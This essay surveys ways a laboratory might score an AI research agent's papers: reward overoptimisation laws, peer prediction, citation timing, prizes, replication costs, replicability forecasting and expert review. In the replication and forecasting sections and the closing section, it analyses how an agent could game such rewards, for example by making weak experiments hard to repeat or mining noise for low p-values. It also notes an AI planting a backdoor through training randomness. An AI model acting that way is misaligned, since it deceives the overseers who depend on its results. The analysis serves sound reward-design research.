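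They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which expresses how far a system's outputs have moved from the original system's. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 when n is 100. With d for the square root of KL, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they wear off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on runs with up to 60,000. Larger proxy models gave higher peaks, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising the system for moving too far from the original worked no better than stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward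 Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

The gold score in these experiments came from another model, so they show what happens when one learned judge stands in for a better one. A laboratory that rewards research has no gold score to locate the peak unless it pays for a gold evaluation, a more expensive and more trusted test run after the work is finished.

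Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise can't cause the downturn. One possible cause is heavy-tailed error, in which very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the review score is exactly right for 99 papers in 100, but a flaw in the scoring gives the hundredth a huge random bonus unrelated to its value. With 10 papers to choose from, usually none has the bonus, and the winner's expected true value is 1.39. With 100 papers it drops to 0.92. With 1,000, a paper with the bonus almost certainly wins, and the expected value is close to zero. The laboratory would do best to stop at about 20 papers.

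Limiting how far training may move the agent does not necessarily help. Suppose the error in the score exceeds any large number L with probability 1/L², and training teaches the agent to produce a paper with an error above a million once in every thousand attempts. The average score rises by at least 1,000 points, although the other 999 papers are no better than before. The KL divergence from the original agent is only about 0.02, far less than the 3.6 for choosing the best of 100 papers.

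Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They model the task as choosing among independent draws from a normal distribution with the help of M comparisons. If σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the limit on KL, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question, the gain is at most

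σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Past a certain point, then, raising K brings no gain unless M also grows, and M has to grow enormously. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only 37%. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, the peak gold score rose in line with √(ln M), although ln M fitted almost as well. The pattern held when the researchers randomly flipped a third of the labels.

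Collecting more comparisons averages out random noise but not a bias that all the reviewers share. If every reviewer overrates large experiments, a proxy trained on a million of their comparisons will overrate them too. Still, the result gives a laboratory with a limited budget for expert reviews a rough idea of when to stop optimising against a proxy trained on those reviews.

### Scoring answers against each other

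Other methods don't use an outcome. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which asks people for their own answer to a question and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose reviewers say whether a result will hold up. If 30% say no and the average prediction was 20%, "no" scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, while "yes" scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13, even though most reviewers chose it. Reviewers also get points for accurate predictions. Answering honestly raises a person's expected score because someone who holds an opinion should take that as some evidence that others hold it too, and so should expect it to be more common than the group predicts.

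Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, uses one person's report to forecast another's and grades the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Suppose half of all papers are sound and two reviewers each judge soundness correctly 80% of the time, independently. If the first thinks a paper is sound, there is a 68% chance that the second does too. Under a logarithmic score, the first reviewer expects −0.63 for reporting this honestly and −0.90 for lying, if the second is honest.

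But if both reviewers call every paper sound without reading it, each earns ln 0.68, or −0.39, more than either would earn by being honest. Later versions of the method remove this loophole, but they still usually assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed and that people don't coordinate their lies.

A more serious problem for research is that the method can reward a mistake that everyone makes, even when no reviewer lies. Suppose reviewers respond to how fluently a paper is written, which has nothing to do with whether it is sound. Half of papers seem fluent, and any two reviewers agree 95% of the time. A reviewer who goes by fluency scores −0.20 on average. One who checks the data and reports on soundness agrees with the others only half the time and scores −1.52.

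Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train language models. An answer A from one model earns a reward according to how much it helps a small "expert" model predict another model's answer B:

log P(B | A) − log P(B).

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then had four copies of a model, one of them told to deceive, answer questions from 85 fields, and trained the damaged model to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. In separate tests, models that judged answers directly did worse than guessing at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size,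 whereas peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

This is encouraging for cases where the judge is weaker than the system it judges. But only one of the four copies was deceptive, the theory covers only models that deceive on their own, and the researchers leave collusion as an open problem. They also measured accuracy against known answers, which they had withheld during training. Copies of one model are also likely to share its misconceptions, and a false belief they all hold would help the expert predict their answers just as well as a true one.

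According to Qiu and colleagues, a model that knows more than the others can still score well, because someone who has solved a hard problem can often guess where other people will go wrong. This works for a hard exam question, where the wrong answers are related to the right one. But a new discovery may be unrelated to anything the other models would say, in which case P(B | A) equals P(B) and the discovery earns no reward.

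## How long citations, prizes and practical use take to appear

A laboratory that lets people read its agent's papers could reward the agent years later for what became of each paper, instead of relying on early measures. Researchers have measured how long such outcomes take to appear, using citations, Nobel Prizes and the adoption of medical treatments. Waiting would still leave two difficulties. An outcome such as a new treatment usually draws on many papers, so somebody has to decide how much credit each one deserves. Also, nobody observes what would have happened without the paper, and another team might have published the same result a few months later.

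### How many years of citations predict the rest

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, modelled how a paper gathers citations, using 463,348 papers that the Physical Review journals published between 1893 and 2010. In the model, papers with many citations are easier to notice and so attract more, while interest in any paper fades as later work absorbs its ideas. Papers also differ in "fitness", which stands for how new and important other researchers find them. The number of citations after time t is

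c(t) = m(exp[λ Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)] − 1).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and m is a constant set at 30, roughly the number of references in a paper. The other three parameters vary by paper: λ is its relative fitness, μ determines how soon citations arrive, and σ determines how slowly they tail off. Φ approaches 1 over time, so a paper's lifetime citation total is m(e^λ − 1), which depends only on its fitness.

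For one paper, the best fit was λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2. With time in days, the formula gives a lifetime total of 499 citations, with about 33 after two years, 113 after five (less than a quarter of the total), 231 after ten and 422 after thirty.

Very early citation counts are a poor guide to a paper's fitness. Papers with equal counts at year two later diverged. Papers of equal fitness in *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B* gathered citations at different speeds at first, but their totals had largely converged by year 20. A reward based on two years of citations would therefore partly reward publishing in a journal whose papers are cited quickly.

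Wang and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to the first five years of citations for Physical Review papers from the 1960s. Thirty years after publication, 93.5% of the papers were within the predicted range, and fitting to ten years of data gave better predictions. Three older models underestimated the citations of more than half the papers by more than two standard deviations. Guo and Suo (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"*, claim that the derivation contains an error, but this would not affect the test, which compares the fitted curve with real counts.

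Most papers attract few citations, so a high success rate across all papers is weak evidence of success on the few that matter most. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021) examined 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968 and argued that ten years of data are very unlikely to predict the 50-year counts of the highly cited ones, because at ten years those papers look like many others. Wang and colleagues also found that early and late citations were correlated for most papers, but not for those that ended up with the most citations. Their model also cannot predict the effect of events outside a paper's own history, such as the rise of network science, which sharply increased citations to Erdős and Rényi's work on random graphs after four decades. Five to ten years of data may therefore be enough to score an ordinary paper, but a laboratory hoping for breakthroughs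 would need longer.

### Sleeping beauties

A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that goes almost unnoticed for years and then attracts a burst of citations. Earlier researchers had picked these papers out with arbitrary cut-offs for the length of the sleep and the size of the burst. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the cut-offs with a "beauty coefficient", B. They draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year, c₀, to its citations in its peak year, t_m. The coefficient adds up how far the real count c_t falls below that line each year:

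B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), for t from 0 to t_m,

where ℓ_t is the height of the line in year t. Dividing by c_t makes a shortfall count for less in years when the paper was already attracting citations. Suppose a paper starts with no citations and peaks at 20 in its tenth year.

| Years since publication | Citations that year | Height of the line | Added to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
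| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 16 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 10 | 18 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

This paper has B = 47. Its "awakening" comes in year 7, when the count is furthest below the line. A paper whose citations grow steadily to their peak has B = 0.

A real and much more extreme case is Clarence Zener's 1951 paper on magnetic compounds of manganese, with B = 1,722. It received few citations a year until 1994, when the number rose suddenly, reaching a peak in 2000. A laboratory that set its reward after five years, or even after forty, would have given the paper very little.

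Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers in the natural and social sciences. The number of papers fell smoothly as B rose, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and normal papers. The top 1%, some 220,000 papers, begins at about B = 33, so it would include the invented paper in the table. Sleeping beauties look much rarer under stricter definitions. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) found that of 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years, only 52 averaged at least five a year over the next two. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) gives a medical paper with few or no citations in its first five years about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty.

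Long delays are therefore uncommon, but they affect some important work. Ke and colleagues' top 15 includes the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete (awakening in 1994) and Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis (awakening in 2002). The burst of citations often comes when researchers in another field find a use for the paper. For about 80% of the top thousand, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines.

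Citations can also lag behind use. Statisticians relied on principal component analysis for decades before 2002, so changing citation habits probably explain part of Pearson's late surge. The study also could not include papers that had never been cited, which made up nearly 13 million of the about 35 million in its database. Many of those were recent, and many were presumably of little value, but the data would not reveal a brilliant paper among them.

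### Nobel Prizes

A prize committee can judge research by more than its citation count, but prizes take even longer to appear than citations. In *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014), Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues dated each winning discovery using the Nobel Foundation's website, publication records and biographies, then measured the time from discovery to award.

| Field | Awarded within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | After more than 20 years, before 1940 | More than 20 years, after 1985 |
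|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

Part of the delay is the time needed to check whether a discovery is right. Peter Higgs and François Englert received the 2013 Nobel Prize in Physics for theoretical work from the 1960s, a year after experimenters at CERN found the particle it predicted. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) reports that the committee took more than twice as long to recognize discoveries that scientists observed before understanding them as it took to recognize those they had predicted.

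But some of the delay may come from a backlog, which grows if important discoveries outnumber prizes, even when the committee sees their importance at once. Becattini and colleagues consider this explanation but prefer another, that groundbreaking discoveries are becoming rarer. The dates alone can't show which is right. The committee also makes no posthumous awards, so the figures leave out discoveries whose discoverers died before they would have been recognised.

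Prizes and citations are both judgments by people, and they influence each other, so they are not independent checks on a paper's value. According to *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008), winning raises a scientist's standing among their peers, which brings more citations.

### The 17 years from medical research to practice

In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 papers on how long medical research takes to reach patients. Three of the papers arrived at the often-quoted figure of 17 years, but they measured different things. One measured the time from original research to use in practice. Another followed four generations of papers behind advances in the care of newborn babies, and the third gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market.

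| Interval measured | Typical delay in years | Range in years |
|---|---|---|
| Original research to use in practice | 17 | not given |
| Four generations of papers on newborn care | 17 | 13–21 |
| Drug discovery to sale | 12 | 10–17 |
| Publication to a UK clinical guideline | 8 | 0–49 |
| First description of a treatment to a highly cited paper on it | 24 | 14–44 (middle half) |

The figure in the first row adds up delays from separate studies of different stages. One of those stages took 6 to 13 years, so the total could be anywhere from 17 to 23 years. The first row is also the only estimate whose end point was use in practice. Most of the others stopped at a publication or a guideline, which is easier to date. Morris and colleagues suspect that the agreement on 17 years may partly reflect how hard it is to trace anything further back. They object to averages in general, because funders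 need to know how the delay varies between treatments.

Adoption isn't proof of value either. Doctors gave heart attack patients lidocaine as a preventive for 25 years without evidence that it worked, so a laboratory that rewarded uptake would have given the lidocaine research a high reward. Clot-dissolving drugs did not become a standard recommendation until six years after a review of the evidence could have supported them.

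### Machine learning moves faster

Machine-learning researchers post their papers online before publication, often with code, so others can use the work within days. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, measured the effect on 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. Among papers that reached 25 citations, the average time to get there fell from about 1,150 days to about 700. For the most cited fifth of papers, the time to reach 100 citations fell from about 1,100 days to 800 between 2010 and 2019, and in computer vision to 400. Li, Jin and colleagues tentatively attribute this to standard benchmarks that make results quick to reproduce.

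These averages probably overstate the acceleration. A paper from 2023 can be in the sample only if it reached 25 citations quickly, while a paper from 2003 had two decades to qualify. The field has also grown enormously, so there are more authors to cite new papers. Even so, the fall in computer vision is too large to dismiss.

Even taken at face value, 700 days is far too long for training. With that delay, 100 rounds would take about 190 years, compared with 500 years for a five-year delay. Human working habits also limit how short the delay can be. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) tracked 1,527 conference submissions in two-month periods and found that citations peaked around the deadlines of major conferences, when other researchers were finishing their papers.

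Faster citations may also measure shorter-lived attention. *Paper Espresso* (2026) finds that the median AI research topic takes eight months to reach its peak and then loses half its prominence within a month. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) finds that 62.2% of citations in recent reward-model papers go to work less than two years old. In astronomy, by contrast, *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (2025) finds that citations to the most successful papers are still accelerating decades after publication. A citation count at two years may capture most of the attention a machine-learning paper will ever get, but it can't show whether the paper made a lasting contribution or was only fashionable.

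### Dividing the credit

Suppose the laboratory does wait, and a treatment based partly on its agent's paper saves lives. That paper might be three citations back from the final trial. If each paper cites 30 others, as many as 27,000 papers could be that far back, though the number will be smaller because many of the citations will overlap.

The laboratory can't solve this by asking how much would be lost without each paper. If a treatment needs one paper's discovery about the disease and another paper's method for making the drug, this approach credits each paper with the treatment's full value, and the total credit is twice what the treatment is worth. Somebody has to choose a rule for splitting the value.

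Citations partly follow reputation. *Scooped!* (Hill and Stein, 2025) compares pairs of teams that independently finished the same protein structure before either result was public. The pairs come from the Protein Data Bank, an archive where biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins. It keeps each structure hidden until about the time of publication, usually two to six months after deposit. When a prominent laboratory published before a little-known one, its paper received 65% of the pair's citations, but when the little-known laboratory published first, its paper received only 46%. The two papers in a pair reported essentially the same structure, so it is hard to explain the gap by what they contributed.

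### Whether someone else would have found it

These races also show that without the winning paper, the structure would still have come out within months, because the losing team had already finished. Hill and Stein identified 1,611 races, involving about 5% of the projects in their data from 1999 to 2017. That figure covers only races in which both teams had deposited their results, so it leaves out rivals who gave up earlier or would have started a year later. But a protein structure has one right answer, which makes duplication more likely than in fields with open-ended questions.

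A paper's value depends heavily on how much sooner it makes a result known. If a result is worth 10 units a year once people know it, a paper that brings it forward by six months contributes 5 units, while one that brings it forward by 20 years contributes 200. Both papers might receive the same number of citations.

Sociologists of science have long asked how often someone else is close behind a discovery. Robert Merton held that discoveries are potentially multiple, and that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation" (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014). He had 264 historical cases, and Dean Simonton later collected 1,434. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) looked for more in citation data. They took 12,564 influential papers that had each displaced an earlier one, meaning that later authors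 tended to cite the new paper without the old. They counted papers that had displaced the same predecessor as versions of one breakthrough. Their examples include Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who reformulated Gödel's incompleteness results in different ways in 1936 and 1937.

Their conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions goes further than their evidence. Two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. They checked whether a displacing paper and its predecessor shared a field, and found that they did 62% of the time, against 1.5% by chance, but a field here can be as broad as molecular biology. The number of simultaneous discoveries also depends heavily on the definition. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classed 64 of 80 annotated papers as simultaneous discoveries,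 but only 34 of those were independent. In the other 30 cases, the same authors had spread their findings over several publications. Lists of multiple discoveries also can't show how many ideas only one person would ever have had.

An operator could, in principle, measure what publication adds through random erasure, which means withholding some of an agent's papers at random, releasing the rest, and seeing how much sooner the released results become known. This would take years and would give an average over many papers rather than a reward for any one of them.

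A result can also be rediscovered so late that the first paper had little to do with the rediscovery. *Re-inventing Willis* lists mathematical results that several people found independently, including the rule that the more an item already has of something, such as citations, the faster it gains more. Herbert Simon published a version in 1955, and Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert arrived at it again in 1999. A researcher who learned the rule from the 1999 paper and cites Simon out of courtesy raises the citation count of his 1955 paper without having learned anything from it.

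## What replication projects cost and what they settle

Citations, prizes and clinical use all depend on whether other people happen to take up a piece of research. In a replication, researchers deliberately pick a published claim and test it again with new data. A laboratory that wanted to reward its agent for being right would probably choose this check. Large projects have tried to replicate hundreds of published studies, so there is good evidence of what replication costs and how much it settles.

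### About half of published claims pass

The simplest test of a replication's success is whether its result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. By convention, a result is significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original results, 97% were significant, compared with 36% of the replications, and the replication effects were on average half as large. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen (62%) replicated, and the effects across all 21 replications averaged about half the original size.

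The SCORE programme, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, covered more fields. It began in 2019 and published its main results in April 2026. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams started replications of 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. By the significance test, 49% of the papers replicated, while about 10% gave a significant result that contradicted the original. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

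A failed replication does not show that the original claim was false. The typical SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported, but only about a 64% chance if the true effect was half that size. Some of the failed replications therefore probably missed real effects that the original papers had overstated. The effects were also bound to be somewhat smaller on average when replicated, because the teams repeated only positive results, and a study is more likely to come out positive when luck has inflated its effect.

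### Four years and $53,000 an experiment

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology ran from 2013 to 2020. Its organisers picked 53 papers from among the most cited and most read of 2010 to 2012, and planned to repeat 193 experiments from them. They published reviewed plans for 87 experiments. Laboratories started 76 and completed only 50, from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains why so few were completed.

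None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough for another team to repeat it without asking the authors. The authors were extremely helpful for about a quarter of the experiments, but for about a third they gave no help or never replied. The team could get no original data for 68% of the experiments. One group agreed to share a plasmid, a small loop of DNA for putting a gene into cells, but the legal agreement was still unfinished more than a year later, so the team made the plasmid itself. Another experiment required at least 80% of the cells to carry a particular gene. The team never reached that level, even with advice from the original authors, and gave up, so it could not test the claim that killing certain blood-vessel cells shrinks brain tumours.

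Each replication took an average of 197 weeks, nearly four years, from choosing a paper to acceptance of the finished replication. Laboratory work took 90 of those weeks, and planning, review and writing took most of the rest. The final cost was about $53,000 per experiment, so scoring 1,000 experiments at that price would cost a laboratory $53 million. Early in the project, Grens's *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks* reported that the estimated cost per study had risen from $25,000–35,000 to about $40,000, and that the organisers were cutting their plan from 50 papers to 37.

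An AI agent could remove some of the obstacles to replication by saving every protocol, dataset and line of code as it works. But if the laboratory based the agent's reward only on completed replications, the agent could avoid bad scores by making its doubtful experiments hard to repeat. Counting every unfinished replication as a failure would remove that incentive, but it would also penalise work that needs rare materials or difficult techniques.

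### Success depends on the rule

People can disagree about whether a finished replication succeeded. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) used seven rules to compare original results with their replications. The table applies these rules to an invented case and gives the pass rates for the project's positive results, counting only those for which the original papers reported numbers. In the invented case, the original study found an effect of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20, and a larger replication found 0.15 with a standard error of 0.10.

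| Rule for success | Invented case | Cancer biology effects that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Pass | 79% |
| Same direction and significant | Fail | 43% |
| Original effect within the replication's confidence interval | Fail | 18% |
| Replication effect within the original's confidence interval | Pass | 43% |
| Replication effect within the prediction interval | Pass | 58% |
| Replication effect at least as large as the original | Fail | 3% |
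| Significant when both studies are combined | Pass | 62% |

A confidence interval is the range of effects that fits one study's data reasonably well. A prediction interval is wider because it allows for chance error in both the original study and the replication. Combining the two invented studies gives an effect of 0.22 with a standard error of 0.09, which is significant even though the replication alone is not.

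For an overall verdict, Errington and colleagues dropped the first rule and the "at least as large" rule, and required a pass on at least three of the other five. The invented case narrowly succeeds by this standard, and 40% of the positive effects succeeded. Results also depended on the choice of rule in SCORE, a larger project, where Tyner and colleagues applied 13 rules and found success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

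The choice of replication criterion would matter even more if an agent trained against it. Pure noise passes the same-direction rule half the time. The prediction interval is widest when the original result is uncertain, so an agent could pass more often by running small, noisy experiments. Under the combined rule, an exaggerated original result helps a weak replication pass. Requiring the original effect to fall within the replication's confidence interval is harder to exploit, but it fails an honest study that overestimated the effect by chance.

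People also dispute what counts as repeating a study. In *Making sense of replications*, Nosek and Errington (2017) ask what it means to repeat a method and which results qualify as the same. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its subject. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, or the current president, or the leader of whatever country the participants live in. The right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered to the original claim.

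These disputes get worse once reviewers know the result. Reviewers of one cancer replication saw the plan in advance and did not object to its use of some different cell lines from the same type of tumour. When the replication failed to find a significant effect, reviewers pointed to the cell lines as a possible reason and asked the team to call the result "inconclusive". Errington and colleagues declined because nobody had tested that explanation. Having reviewers approve the plan first did not prevent the argument, but it put their earlier view on record.

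A laboratory could avoid much of this by fixing the protocol and the statistical rule before anyone collects data. It would still have to choose what "true" means for its reward, but the choice would be public and the same for every paper.

### Forecasting the verdict

If a replication takes four years, a forecast of its result would be a useful early measure. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if the study replicates, so a price of 70 cents implies a 70% chance of replication. Anna Dreber and colleagues tried this on studies from the psychology project in 2015, and other teams followed. Twardy (2021), who led a later market for SCORE, summarised a paper that pooled four such efforts. The markets correctly predicted 73% of 103 replications. A simple model based on the original p-value, the measure behind the 5% convention, did nearly as well.

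SCORE gathered human forecasts for 3,000 papers and checked them against 37 replications. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* reports a median accuracy of 73% for the prediction market and 68% for groups that discussed each claim before giving an estimate. The Center for Open Science's announcement gives higher figures, 76% and 78%, for the best-performing version of each method. If about half of claims replicate, guessing is right about half the time, so the forecasters did clearly better than guessing. But with only 37 cases, the margin of error on the market's 73% is about 14 percentage points either way.

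Automated forecasts have a weaker record. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three AI systems built for SCORE, which roughly matched the spread of human opinion but could not tell replicable claims from the rest. In 2025 the Center for Open Science invited outside teams to submit forecasts. It graded them by Brier score, where lower is better and always forecasting 50% gets 0.25. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compares the three rounds, using each team's best model.

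| Round | Claims | Share that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of the top fifth of forecasts, compared with the bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points higher |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points higher |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points higher |

The abstract of *Predicting Replicability Challenge* gives a median accuracy of 51% in the first round and 63% in the second. Someone who forecast success every time would have scored 52% and 55%. The second round shows progress, but the third, which used claims from a separate project on health behaviour, suggests that this progress may not carry over well to new kinds of study. The models in the third round were overconfident about the claims they rated highest. Before that round, the Center for Open Science had said in *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* that automated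 forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a practical way of assessing research.

If these forecasts were used as a reward, they would have the usual weakness of a surrogate. A low p-value is a sign of a sound result partly because people can run only a limited number of analyses before they publish. An agent that runs 1,000 independent analyses on pure noise has a 63% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.001. A forecasting model trained on human papers would rate that result highly, and further training would teach the agent to produce more results like it.

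Forecasting suits a counterfactual oracle, as long as the question is about somebody else's published claim and the operators commit to running the replication if the oracle's answer is erased. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tested a related idea in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, where they used a market to select which experiments to repeat. Like the oracle that advises a funder, a forecasting oracle would get no reward for a discovery of its own.

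### Rerunning the analysis

Reproduction, which repeats the original analysis on the original data, is a much cheaper check than replication, which uses new data. SCORE attempted to reproduce 143 papers and got approximately the published result for 74% of them and exactly the published result for 54%. When the authors had shared both data and code, those figures rose to 91% and 77%.

Language models can do some of this work. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences using large language models* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo et al., 2026) compares models' analyses of the data behind 180 published studies with the original findings. It concludes that the models can support systematic audits but cannot replace expert judgment. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura et al., 2026) describes a system that reruns statistical analyses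 and flags possible problems. The team chose a field where papers use standard models, public datasets and similar-looking tables. Replication with new data is harder to automate. *From Open Science to AI* announces a Center for Open Science benchmark that will test AI agents on it.

If a research agent submitted its data and code, its analysis could be rerun within the episode without anyone reading the paper. The rerun would expose a table that didn't match the data, but not a fluke in the data itself. It also wouldn't show whether the agent had chosen a sensible analysis. When SCORE had at least five analysts reanalyze the data from each of 100 papers in their own way, only 34% of the reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the published effect, although 74% reached the same conclusion.

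Computational research is the easiest to replicate. A computer can rerun many machine-learning experiments from the beginning, with new random settings and fresh test data, and nobody has to order mice or wait for cells to grow. For experiments that are cheap to run, this could shorten the wait for a result from years to hours, and the main cost would be computing time.

### Replicable, popular and useful

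Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy used data from three replication projects in psychology, economics and general science in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021). Papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, so a laboratory can't use citations as a sign of soundness. Even after a replication had failed, only 12% of new citations to the original paper mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting.

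Their finding calls for some caution. The three projects repeated fewer than 150 studies between them, and citation counts are so uneven that a few famous failures could account for much of the gap. The projects also covered fields and journals with different citation habits. A safer conclusion is that heavy citation does not guarantee soundness. The cancer biology project supports this weaker claim, since it chose its papers for their impact and only 46% of the effects it could assess passed its overall test.

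A result can also replicate and still be wrong. If the original study and the replication use the same faulty questionnaire, researchers may find the same effect both times and misinterpret it both times. Tyner and colleagues make this point about their own successful replications. Combining several checks may help, but the SCORE teams found that their measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another.

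A result can also be correct but useless. Suppose an agent must choose between two projects. The first would confirm something nearly everyone already believes. It has a 95% chance of replicating and is worth 1 unit if it does. The second has a 10% chance of replicating and would be worth 100 units. An agent rewarded for replication would choose the first, although the second has an expected value of 10 units, compared with 0.95 for the first. The agent might also learn to report null results. In the cancer project, 80% of the original null results passed the overall test, compared with 40% of the positive ones.

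Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine for deciding which treatments to test in patients. On this view, some false leads are acceptable if the machine also finds treatments that work. They think the project showed that many findings the machine picks out don't hold up, but that judging the machine also requires knowing what happens to the real effects it misses. A replication rate can't show this, because replicators start with published findings.

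### Replication and the four conditions

Replication can meet the first condition, that the question is fully specified in advance, if the laboratory sets the protocol and the rule for success before the experiment begins. But when the claim comes from an agent's own research, the laboratory can set these only after reading the agent's answer to find out what the claim is.

Only the last step of a replication meets the second condition, an automatic record of the outcome. A program can apply the statistical rule once the data are in, but in most fields people have to design the study, obtain the materials and deal with whatever goes wrong. The third condition also fails, because the cancer project's 197 weeks are too long for any ordinary training episode. Some computational experiments could meet both conditions, because a machine can run them quickly from start to finish.

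Replication also fails the fourth condition whenever people carry it out, because they have to read at least the protocol. This is less harmful than letting a reviewer read the paper. The laboratory could give the replicators only a list of instructions, without the agent's arguments or expected result, so that a well-written introduction could not affect what they find. But the agent would still have chosen the experiment, and a successful replication would not show whether the experiment was worth doing.

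## How well experts judge research they have just read

A laboratory that can't wait for citations or pay for replications can still ask an expert to score its agent's paper. The expert can do this within days and can judge things a replication leaves out, such as whether the question was worth asking. But the agent can raise its score by writing persuasively. How much that matters depends on how well experts can tell good research from research that only looks good.

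### Whether checking is easier than producing

AI safety researchers have argued about how well people can judge research because some of these researchers hope to give AI systems the job of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation, so people can supply a training signal for work they could not have done themselves.

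Some of his examples are mathematical puzzles that are very hard to solve, although anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and customers can compare phones they could never build. His research example is NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where he estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

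Leike also lists cases where the principle fails. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure what is in them without laboratory equipment, and low-quality products often flood the market. He expects deliberately deceptive work to be much harder to check than honest work. For example, an AI could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would approve the code.

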